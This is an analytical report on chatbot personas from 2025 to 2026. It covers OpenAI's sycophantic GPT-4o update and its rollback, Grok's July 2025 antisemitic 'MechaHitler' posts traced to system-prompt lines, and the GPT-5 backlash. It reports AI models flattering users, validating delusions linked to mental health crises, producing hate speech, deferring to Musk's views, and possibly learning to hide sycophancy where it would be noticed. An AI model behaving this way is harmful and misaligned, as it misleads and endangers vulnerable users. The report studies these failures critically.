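### From impressive demos to usage figures

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the April update. He had joined OpenAI in 2022 after product jobs at companies including Dropbox and Instacart. He told the Times that OpenAI used to judge success by whether researchers' demonstrations impressed people, as the image generator DALL-E had. In early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT, over periods from an hour to a month. Turley called the move "controversial at the time" and recalled colleagues asking why it would matter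 whether people used the product. By April 2025 the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

Unlike a demo, which has to please an audience only once, a product with a good return rate has to bring people back. They may return for correct answers, out of habit or because they enjoy being admired, and the return rate alone doesn't show which. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company pays attention to returning users "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to." This is often true, since people abandon tools that don't help them. But employees say that HH had a better return rate and also flattered users more, so the return rate didn't reveal the flattery to OpenAI and may have hidden it.

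Some respected people in AI believed that OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose and withdrew the update only because users objected. Lambert disagrees and blames a "simple training (and evaluation, so, tooling) error." He points out that longer use raises OpenAI's costs. He also spoke to leading people who train model behaviour at several companies, and reports that user retention "isn't remotely on their radar."

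Lambert's sources and the Times's may both be right, because they describe different stages of the work. Engineers can train a dozen versions without considering retention, but if managers use return rates to choose among them, the public will still get the version that brings people back most often.

OpenAI remained interested in user feedback after it withdrew the update. In a December 2025 memo, Altman called for "better use of user signals" and wrote that OpenAI "should be at the top of things like LM arena," according to Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*.

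### The version that OpenAI restored

OpenAI said that it had returned users to "an earlier version" with more balanced behaviour, but did not name it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, a version from late March. OpenAI's release notes are consistent with this. The last update to GPT-4o before the April one is dated 27 March, and on 29 April the company recorded that it had reverted "the most recent update." OpenAI withdrew HH and restored the March version. eWeek traced the sycophancy to the 27 March update, which could suggest to readers that OpenAI had withdrawn that version instead.

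eWeek still had a point, because GG was part of the problem. Altman had complained that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying," and the Times counts GG as one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than the version before it, and the company did not want to lose those gains. After the rollback, hundreds of millions of people were therefore using a version that OpenAI's chief executive had just criticised for flattery.

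This also shows the limits of a rollback. A model's persona and abilities are released together, so a company that goes back to last month's persona also has to accept last month's abilities, such as its skill at mathematics.

Early descriptions of GPT-4o's March update did not suggest that it would flatter users. OpenAI's release notes described the model as slightly more concise and clear, with fewer emojis, and early testers thought it understood better what they meant. Willison (2025) noted in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT* that it had also taken second place on the LM Arena leaderboard, behind Gemini 2.5. Nine days later, Meta advertised the same rank for its experimental Maverick model. Maverick's enthusiasm was obvious from the formatting and length of its responses, but a model can also flatter people in short, tidy paragraphs.

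ChatGPT may have begun flattering users before GG. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. GG appeared only on 27 March, so some of these people had probably been talking to its predecessor. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, traced the flattery back even further. According to The Decoder, he said ChatGPT had learned to flatter because users were extremely sensitive to honest analysis of their personalities. Parakhin did not work at OpenAI, and the company has not confirmed his explanation.

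Two experts Goldman consulted doubted that any quick fix would work. Sanmi Koyejo, who studies trustworthy AI at Stanford University, thought that fully addressing sycophancy would take substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. Adler warned that a company might tell a model not to be sycophantic and instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious." HH was conspicuous enough for users to notice within a day or two, but a more subtly sycophantic model could have stayed in place for months.

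The Times describes ChatGPT as a "yes-man echo chamber" for some people throughout that spring and summer. It found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot. Nine went to hospital and three died. The cases show that the danger remained after OpenAI withdrew HH, but not how much of the harm came from GG, since the report does not sort them by version and some of the people might have had a crisis anyway. OpenAI was also unlikely to detect the danger because its investigators were then searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not signs of distress. GG remained the default until a later update replaced it, and in August OpenAI moved to GPT-5, which the Times describes as less validating.

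### What OpenAI promised

In its statement of 29 April, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight in the feedback it collects, to steer training and system prompts away from sycophancy, and to let more users test a model before release. It also promised to let ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users choose from multiple default personalities. Joanne Jang, who led the Model Behavior team, told Reddit users that OpenAI was still looking for a default that everyone might find palatable, a goal she called "not feasible but we need to get somewhere," according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT could have multiple preset personalities for you to interact with*.

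On 2 May the company added commitments about how it would approve releases:

- It would treat personality, like hallucination, deception and reliability, as a possible reason to block a launch, even when the evidence came only from testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to the checks before release.
- It would give more weight to spot checks and to staff conversations with a model.
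- It would sometimes offer an early "alpha" version to users who wanted to give feedback.
- It would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The first of these is the most important because it would have let the Model Behavior team's objection stop HH. OpenAI did not specify who would make the final decision or how strong an objection had to be to block a release. The clearest sign that OpenAI had kept the promise would be a release held back because of the model's manner, despite good metrics.

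*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* points out that OpenAI did not promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, and argues that it should use them only to assess a finished model. OpenAI has a reasonable defense, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The proposed remedy would also leave part of the problem in place, because OpenAI had already used users' approval to help assess HH, the version it later withdrew, and HH did very well.

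Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former federal technologists, points out that OpenAI had published summaries of its fixes but no technical details, and had not arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them. The brief asks who authorised the release, how the update scored on OpenAI's internal measures, and how the company told users that it had given them answers that, in its own words, could raise safety concerns. Investigators may yet find out. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reported that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention in June 2026.

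### A launch with very little marketing

The April update is weak evidence that launch marketing shapes personas. OpenAI held no livestream or demo that the model could have been tuned for. The company expected "a fairly subtle update" and said it did not proactively announce it. Altman's post did present the new personality as a selling point, and OpenAI said the model had better "vibes," according to Neowin. But a post on X written after training ended cannot have influenced that training.

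There is little sign of schedule pressure either. Georgetown Law cites a Financial Times report, published two weeks before the update, that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. The report is relevant, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test to shorten, and neither the company nor the employees who spoke to the Times described any other test that HH missed for lack of time.

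Selection pressure fits the record much better. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Nolan quotes, compared the update to New Coke, the sweeter Coca-Cola of 1985 that won taste tests and then angered customers. Flattering answers "probably win a side-by-side," she wrote, but users hate flattery when it is everywhere. The first half of her guess is supported by a 2023 Anthropic study, cited by Georgetown Law, in which models trained to predict human preferences often favoured well-written sycophantic answers over accurate ones.

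The Times's sources describe how HH performed against the other versions, but not how much those versions flattered people. If they had all learned from the same reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and flattered about as much as HH, then the problem arose in training and the trial merely failed to catch it.

It's also uncertain how many people disliked HH. The Times attributes the backlash to OpenAI's "most vocal users," and Lambert wonders whether HH might have been a better assistant for most purposes and bad only for personal reflection and debate. OpenAI watched usage and feedback closely over that weekend, when everyone had the new version, but has not published the figures, which would show whether ordinary users were as annoyed as the people posting screenshots.

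## Grok's advertised character and the failures of July 2025

xAI advertised Grok's character from the day it announced the chatbot, whereas OpenAI did little to advertise the persona it withdrew in April 2025. In *Announcing Grok* (2023), xAI described an AI modelled on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, with "a bit of wit" and "a rebellious streak," and told people who hated humour not to use it. It also promised answers to "spicy questions" that most other AI systems rejected. TechRadar's *Elon Musk's new AI chatbot will answer the 'spicy' questions* called humour Grok's main difference from ChatGPT.

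xAI published this when Grok was an early prototype, open to a limited number of people in the United States, so feedback from a mass of users can't have produced the character. That makes Grok a clearer case of design pressure than Siri or GPT-4o's voice, although the traits may simply have been to the taste of Elon Musk, xAI's founder. TechRadar thought the chatbot was "very much" made in his image.

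The pitch later became more political. Musk advertised Grok as the most "based" chatbot, which Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* explains as the one least compromised by liberal dogma.

### From slogan to instructions

Anyone on X, Musk's social network, can tag "@grok" in a post and get a public reply. xAI steers those replies partly through the system prompt, which caused trouble twice in early 2025. In February, users found an instruction that stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. The company blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts, including one about a cat drinking water. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. It promised to publish its prompts, restrict who could edit them and monitor Grok constantly,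 according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations*.

Less is known about how xAI trained the character. In June, Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and promised to retrain it. According to *'Improved' Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood's 'Jewish executives'* (Ha, 2025), he said it had learned from "far too much garbage" and asked X users for "divisive facts" that were politically incorrect but true. xAI has not disclosed whether it trained Grok on their replies. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told PolitiFact that Grok had learned partly from X posts, which can be full of conspiracy theories.

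### From 4 July to 12 July

On Friday 4 July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly." By Sunday, Ha was reporting that Grok had criticised Democrats and Hollywood's "Jewish executives." The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* reports that xAI changed Grok's published prompt that evening, telling it to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that the previous version had only warned Grok against automatically deferring to the media.

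At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, xAI changed some of the code behind the @grok account. The company later said the change had accidentally added retired instructions to the bot's prompt.

On Tuesday 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks, some of them unprompted, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI disabled the account's replies at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the code change, but people could still talk to Grok in private, KEYT reported. The company said it was removing the posts and had acted to block hate speech before Grok published it. That night it deleted the "politically incorrect" line, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames user prompts for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts*.

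On Wednesday, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please." eWeek reported that Turkish authorities had opened a criminal investigation into posts that allegedly insulted President Erdoğan, and that a court had restricted access to Grok's content.

Late that night in California, Musk presented a new model, Grok 4, in a broadcast of about an hour. As many as 1.5 million people were watching at one point, according to PinkNews' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 4 in the wake of Nazi controversy* (2025). Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) reports that Musk first called the model smarter than "almost all graduate students" and, within minutes, "better than Ph.D. level." He also said that seeking the truth was the most important thing for AI safety, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk spent almost an hour talking about Grok* (2025). Neither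 he nor his staff mentioned the previous day's posts.

xAI apologised for Grok's "horrific behavior" late on Friday 11 July and published a technical explanation, which *Groks instructies* reproduces in full.

### How a few lines could have this effect

xAI said it had run experiments to find out which of the old instructions caused the behaviour, and it blamed three. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct." Another told it to understand the tone of a post and "reflect that in your response." The third told it to reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging."

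On X, Grok's prompt consisted of xAI's instructions followed by a thread written by strangers. If several people are trading jokes about Jewish surnames and one of them tags Grok, a likely reply under ordinary instructions is a short explanation of why the claim behind the jokes is false. An instruction to match the thread's tone makes a sneering reply more likely, and an instruction to be engaging makes a dull refusal less likely. Telling the model not to fear causing offence weakens another reason for restraint.

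Bing's chatbot had also picked up its users' tone in 2023, but Microsoft regarded that as a fault. xAI had at some point instructed Grok to match its users' tone.

### A faulty update or the brand

xAI called the code change the root cause and said it was "independent of the underlying language model." The timing supports this, since the worst posts appeared within hours of the change. The company also reran the threads that had set Grok off and said that deleting the instructions had solved the problem. It gave no figures from these experiments, however, and outsiders could not repeat them. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, points out that the line about offending people did not appear anywhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. The company had begun publishing them after the May incident so that people could see what it was telling Grok, but two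 months later the instructions that it blamed were missing from the public record.

The code change also can't explain the remarks about "Jewish executives", which Ha reported on Sunday, more than a day before the change. Those answers were milder than Tuesday's, but they suggest that the model, or instructions already in place, had begun to produce antisemitic themes.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* called xAI's explanation that a bug was to blame "a flimsy excuse" and traced the episode to Musk's efforts to build his politics into Grok. The best evidence for his influence comes from a New York Times test, which The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* summarises. Reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through its developer interface, using the system prompts that xAI had published at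 different times. By 11 July, the prompt changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A business version that ran without these instructions gave much more neutral answers.

The test is good evidence that xAI's prompts gave Grok much of its political character, but a rightward tilt is much less extreme than praising Hitler. The "politically incorrect" line was probably not enough to cause that praise by itself. xAI soon restored a version of the line, adding a request for "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims."

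Another objection concerns training. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison (2025) quotes, argued that a change to the system prompt could not push other companies' models into Nazism, so xAI must have been looser about safety. Giving rival models the same instructions and threads would test this, but Bicking cited no such test. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) lends him some support, acknowledging that earlier versions of Grok were susceptible to "hijacking via injected instructions."

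A bug and xAI's branding can both help explain the failures. An accident may have put the old instructions back into use, but xAI had originally written them for this bot, and they closely follow its advertising. They called Grok "maximally based" and invited it to make jokes. In a thread full of extremists, those instructions worked against xAI's promise of a truthful assistant.

There is no evidence that the Grok 4 launch caused the faulty update, although they were only two days apart. xAI said it normally tests the bot, before releasing changes, against the kinds of people who use X. Either those tests missed the old instructions or nobody ran the tests on this update. The company said it had since added more pre-release checks.

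### Grok 4's missing safety report

xAI launched Grok 4 without a system card. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the company had joined others in promising to disclose what its models could do and how it assessed their risks. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at its competitor Anthropic, called the omission "reckless," according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

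Users soon found faults in Grok 4's persona. When asked for its surname, the model searched the internet, found the jokes about its predecessor and answered "MechaHitler." When asked what it thought about a contested subject, it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion first. According to xAI, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions, so it looked for what the company or Musk had said. One short question could reveal either fault, so a pre-launch test of Grok's character might well have caught them.

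xAI's model card is dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch, and covers the versions available by then. It reports a sycophancy rate of 0.07 and a political bias score of 0.36. To measure bias, xAI asked paired questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and the reverse. An AI judge then scored the difference in tone from 0 (none) to 1 (significant). The card provides little information about the persona that failed in July, because xAI gave these results only for the developer version, not its consumer apps, and reported no test of how Grok behaved in hostile public threads.

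xAI also wrote in the card that its main safeguard against dishonesty, bias and sycophancy was to forbid them in the system prompt. That is a fragile arrangement for a company whose prompt had just gone wrong.

### Companions

In mid-July, within about a week of the apology, xAI released animated companions in the Grok app, including Ani, a flirtatious anime-style woman, and Rudi, a cartoon red panda. They were optional, so they did not change the default persona, but they gave personality a larger role in xAI's marketing. In 2023 xAI had promoted Grok's wit as a reason to choose it for answering questions, and now it was offering Ani's personality as the product itself.

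xAI had also asked staff to record their facial expressions to help "give Grok a face." Dozens raised concerns and many objected, according to Belanger (2025), in *xAI workers balked over training request to help "give Grok a face"*, who draws on documents seen by Business Insider. It is unclear whether xAI used any of the recordings for the companions. The August model card gives no results for them, so the public cannot tell how xAI had tested characters designed for emotional attachment.

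### Grok's character to late 2026

Grok 4.1, the warmer version released in November 2025, took first place on LMArena, but its sycophancy rate was about three times Grok 4's. xAI documented it more quickly than it had Grok 4, publishing the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) on launch day, and tested the model with the same system prompt that users would get. xAI had relied on instructions to prevent sycophancy in Grok 4, but it trained Grok 4.1 to be less sycophantic and reported that the training worked. The training could have worked even though the rate rose, if the rate would have been higher still without it.

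Grok 4.1 was still rebellious. On the launch page, xAI showed it writing a post in which it discovers that it is conscious, swears and teases Musk.

By April 2026, further training had cut the sycophancy rate to 0.03 or 0.04, depending on the mode, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). Grok 4.20 also went along with users' delusions in 2% of test scenarios, compared with 8% for Grok 4.1. But it did no better than Grok 4 on a test that used pairs of conversations. xAI took real conversations and made two versions of each, changing what the user believed. In a conversation about UFO sightings, for example, the user believed in aliens in only one version. Grok's answers differed substantially in more than a third of the pairs. The test used to measure the sycophancy rate asks factual questions and suggests a wrong answer, so Grok may have learned to correct errors without learning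 to give believers and sceptics the same opinion.

That summer, the company, by then called SpaceXAI, changed how it marketed Grok. In July it pitched Grok 4.5 more as a tool for coding and office tasks than as a consumer chatbot, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), though Musk still called it "maximally truth-seeking." *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (Hall, 2026) said the company seemed to be repairing Grok's reputation. In September the company launched Grok 4.7 with what *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) described as safety upgrades.

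This is stronger evidence of a change in the advertising than of a change in the persona. Business customers have less use for a rebellious assistant, but SpaceXAI has not announced that it retired the old character. In November 2026, Musk said that the team had revised the example answers used to train the next model, Grok 4.8, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). The revision could change Grok's manner, its skills or both.

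### How long repairs take

When Grok answered that misinformation was the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk disliked the answer and promised to "fix that by morning." The answer changed to low fertility rates, a favourite concern of his (Here & Now, 2025). Changing what a model has learned in training takes much longer.

| Fault | Likely source | Repair | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer that Musk disliked | System prompt | New instructions | Promised overnight |
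| Posts of 8 July 2025 | Old instructions added to the prompt | Replies switched off, instructions deleted | 16 hours to switch off, about three more days to explain |
| Grok 4 looking up Musk's views | Trained habit | New instructions, with retraining to follow | Four days for the instructions |
| Grok 4.1's higher sycophancy | Training | More training, in Grok 4.20 | Nearly five months until xAI published a lower rate |

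The last figure is only rough, because Grok 4.20 was a new model and xAI was not working on sycophancy alone. xAI used both kinds of repair to stop Grok from looking up Musk's views. It told Grok not to rely on its developers' public statements, but added that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works," according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). OpenAI had likewise changed ChatGPT's prompt in April 2025 before it could restore an earlier model.

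When a company can change a persona overnight, it can introduce faults as quickly as it fixes them. xAI added the "politically incorrect" line on 6 July, removed it on 8 July, issued new instructions on 11 July and restored an earlier prompt on 15 July. That left little time to test any version on long conversations or hostile threads.

Better training can make a bad prompt more dangerous. xAI found that Grok 4.20 followed system prompts more closely than its predecessors. When the prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32% of test scenarios, compared with 20% for Grok 4.1 and 16% for Grok 4.

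## GPT-5's cooler tone and the return of GPT-4o, August 2025 to February 2026

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, a new model with a deliberately less flattering default persona. Users protested so strongly that Altman promised the next day to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers, and OpenAI then spent months making its newer models warmer. Over the same period, outside reviewers found that GPT-5 responded more safely to people in distress than GPT-4o had.

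### A PhD-level expert and a eulogy

At the launch event, Altman compared using GPT-5 to talking to "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything," according to Enterprise AI World's *OpenAI Debuts GPT-5, Its 'Most Useful Model Yet'*. Axios' *ChatGPT unlocks its next level with OpenAI's major GPT-5 update* (2025) reported that he also likened going back to an earlier model to returning to a blurrier screen after getting used to a new iPhone.

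OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes the model as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o, with fewer unnecessary emojis, and meant to feel like a helpful friend with a doctorate. After the April episode, OpenAI had collected examples that would normally lead a model to agree too readily and trained GPT-5 not to do so. On prompts designed to provoke sycophancy, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6%. The company acknowledged that such reductions can make users less satisfied.

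GPT-5 also came with ChatGPT's first four presets, so anyone who wanted a more supportive tone could turn on "Listener" from the start, at least in text chats.

Wu (2026) recounts in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the GPT-5 launch demonstration. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days, longer than any model since the original one. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that OpenAI retired GPT-4o and seven other models without a transition period. Once an account received GPT-5, its old GPT-4o conversations reopened with the new model, so someone returning to a months-long chat would find a different character answering.

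### What people meant by "cold"

The main ChatGPT forum on Reddit quickly filled with complaints. In one post with 10,000 upvotes, a user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression and praised a warmth "that felt... human," according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Willison quotes another user who had relied on GPT-4o for creative collaboration and roleplay and found GPT-5 different enough to disrupt their work. A student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend."

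That last remark appears in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), an analysis of 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model and 13% described depending on it for work, with some overlap. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so we can't tell from them how common such feelings were among ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users. Lai also found that people who complained of losing their choice of model tended to frame the protest in terms of rights, which suggests that part of the anger was about how OpenAI had removed GPT-4o rather than about GPT-5's manner.

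Reactions also varied by language. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 150 posts from the first two days and found that Japanese users mostly wrote about loss, while English speakers tended more toward anger, criticism and memes.

Some of the coldness came from technical faults. GPT-5 used an automatic switcher to choose between a quick model and a slower "reasoning" model. In an update that Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman said the switcher had been broken for much of the previous day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber."

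In the OpenAI Podcast episode *Shaping Model Behavior in GPT-5.1* (2025), OpenAI product manager Laurentia Romaniuk later described two further problems. ChatGPT was not retaining enough of the earlier conversation, so it could forget after ten turns that someone was having a bad day. The switcher could also send a message about a cancer diagnosis to the reasoning model, which then gave a clinical answer in the middle of a sympathetic conversation. Fixing either fault would make ChatGPT feel warmer without making it more flattering. But Romaniuk said the model's own way of responding was also part of the problem.

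### GPT-4o returns for paying users

On 8 August, Altman wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o." By 12 August, OpenAI had returned GPT-4o to the menu for all paying users, while free users stayed on GPT-5. Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o again.

In *ChatGPT won't remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash* (Heath, 2025), Turley called the decision not to keep offering GPT-4o "a miss" and said the "level of attachment" had surprised him. But there had been earlier signs that users might react this way. Five days before the launch, about 200 people held a mock funeral in a San Francisco warehouse for Anthropic's retired Claude 3 models, according to Platformer. In November 2024, OpenAI and MIT had also asked survey respondents whether a change in ChatGPT's personality would upset them.

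Turley also pointed out that some users felt just as strongly that GPT-5 was better, according to Futurism's *What Obsession?*. Altman was blunter in an 8 August interview, describing the resistance as a wish for a "yes man," according to Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o*.

A few days before the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI publicly admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise "signs of delusion or emotional dependency," so it knew of this weakness when it restored the model. It also could not be sure that the people choosing GPT-4o were adults. ChatGPT's terms allow users from the age of 13, according to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, and OpenAI was still promising age verification in November 2025.

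The company also began to change GPT-5 itself. On the evening of 12 August, Altman said that a coming update would make it warmer but "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o." OpenAI soon released a version that it described as subtly friendlier, saying that people had found GPT-5 too formal. *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*, from Tom's Guide, reports that this change also provoked a backlash. Unlike the return of GPT-4o, the update affected everyone who used the default, including people who had liked the cooler tone.

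### Was GPT-5 safer?

In October 2025, the non-profit Common Sense Media and a team of psychiatrists at Stanford University compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab involved, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at recognizing mental health problems. It also gave advice suited to a particular condition, such as depression or an eating disorder, instead of only recommending a crisis line. However, it could not detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

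The MIT lab that had studied ChatGPT's voice mode also found that GPT-5 handled simulated mental health crises significantly better than earlier models. GPT-5 still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots, the problem closest to the attachment that the protests had revealed. In OpenAI's own comparison, experts judged that GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in mental health conversations, according to EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*.

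GPT-5 was described as safer than GPT-4o, but on 23 October Common Sense Media (2025) rated ChatGPT "High Risk" for teenagers and advised them not to use it for mental health advice. In November, Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) rated chatbots "Unacceptable" for teenagers seeking such support, although it acknowledged that they had become better at handling explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm.

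In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested the protesters' claim. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 emotionally difficult ten-turn conversations, with users including a lonely retiree and a 17-year-old who self-harmed. The researchers ran each conversation five times with each of three OpenAI models, and an automated judge scored every reply from 1 to 10.

| Average score | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
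|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

Some individual scores differed more than the averages. GPT-4o's crisis score fell to 3.6 in the second and third turns of the self-harm conversation, just after the teenager had begun to confide in it, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. But GPT-5-mini was much less careful when advising someone having panic attacks, scoring 7.64 to GPT-4o's 9.68.

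Keeman and Keeman go too far in concluding that users had misdiagnosed the change. They found a difference in empathy too small to distinguish from chance, but their system prompt told every model to "be warm," which may well have removed the difference that people were complaining about. They also tested GPT-5-mini, not the main GPT-5 model, and used the developer interface. The GPT-4o available there may not have matched the one in ChatGPT because, as Wu notes, OpenAI never gave developers a permanent copy of its final version. One of the researchers founded the company that makes the scoring tool, and no clinicians checked its scores. The crisis results are more useful, since they agree with what Stanford and MIT found.

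### Why complaints are a poor guide to safety

People who missed GPT-4o posted about it, so OpenAI heard from them. It was much less likely to hear complaints from people GPT-4o was harming. Someone whose delusion ChatGPT is encouraging may be delighted with it, and a teenager whose distress it has overlooked may not know it should have responded differently. If OpenAI had relied only on complaints and ratings, it could easily have concluded that GPT-4o was the better model for vulnerable people.

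Removing GPT-4o abruptly could also harm users, even if GPT-5 was safer. Casey Fiesler, a professor whom Willison cites, argued that ChatGPT should be more careful with personal advice, but that people who already relied on it could suffer if they lost that support without warning. OpenAI could have made GPT-5 the default for new conversations and given existing GPT-4o users several months to switch.

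As a compromise, OpenAI announced on 2 September that it would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. According to Wu, Turley confirmed later that month that the system could switch models in the middle of a chat. A subscriber who had chosen GPT-4o for its sympathetic tone could therefore lose it just as the conversation became emotional. The switching used the safer model when it mattered most, but it also weakened the choice that OpenAI had restored to users and repeated the jarring change of tone that Romaniuk described.

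In November, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as "roon" called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and wrote, "I hope it dies soon." The post, since deleted, added to the protesters' grievances.

### Code Orange

In mid-October, Altman said OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make ChatGPT more like a friend again. He also planned to let adults have erotic conversations with it.

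OpenAI's own figures left room for doubt about how far it had mitigated the mental health risks. In a sample of conversations from after GPT-5's release, 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, those shares amount to 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking.

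The same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The Times attributed this account to four unnamed employees with access to OpenAI's Slack.

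If they are right, OpenAI's managers saw the cooler persona as a commercial problem. But The Times does not report any instruction in the memo to make ChatGPT warmer, and a company can also attract daily users with faster answers or better search. OpenAI first made GPT-5 warmer about two months before the memo, in response to complaints, though competition may have encouraged it to continue.

### How OpenAI presented GPT-5.1

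OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025 and made its character a main selling point. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) describes the version most people used as "warmer by default" and often surprisingly playful. The company said it had "heard clearly from users" that AI should be enjoyable to talk to as well as smart. On the podcast, research lead Christina Kim said a main goal was to address feedback about GPT-5.

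OpenAI published answers from both models side by side to show the difference. In one example, someone has spilled coffee on themselves before a meeting and asks whether everyone thought they were an idiot. Both models answer no. GPT-5 explains that people overestimate how much others notice, then suggests keeping a stain remover and a spare top at work. GPT-5.1 Thinking, the reasoning version, tells the user, "Most folks would crumble a bit. You handled it," and calls this resilience.

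The reply is kind but mildly sycophantic, since most people do not crumble over spilled coffee. OpenAI chose it to advertise GPT-5.1, so it shows the manner the company expected customers to find appealing, though one selected answer can't show how often the model flattered people.

In another example, GPT-5.1 greets a stressed user with "I've got you, Ron" and mentions everything he has going on lately. His question includes neither his name nor his circumstances, so the model either had information that readers could not see or invented it. The same question asked from a new account would probably get a less personal answer.

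OpenAI also added three presets, renamed two others ("Listener" became "Friendly" and "Robot" became "Efficient"), and began testing separate controls for warmth, conciseness and emoji. It promised to keep GPT-5 available to subscribers for three months so that they could compare it with the new model.

In her post on the launch, Simo acknowledged that what people say they want in the moment may differ from what they want over time. She wrote that if she could edit her husband's traits, she might make him always agree with her, which would be a bad idea. She called the question of where to draw the line central to OpenAI's debates about customisation, but did not say where the company had drawn it.

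Kim's description of her team's research shows why this distinction is hard to maintain in training. The team was developing reward signals from data on how people used ChatGPT, partly to improve its emotional intelligence. A model trained on such signals could learn to notice when someone is upset, or to say whatever keeps that person pleased. OpenAI had already seen the second outcome in April. Kim did not say whether OpenAI had used the new signals to train GPT-5.1.

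### Code red and GPT-5.2

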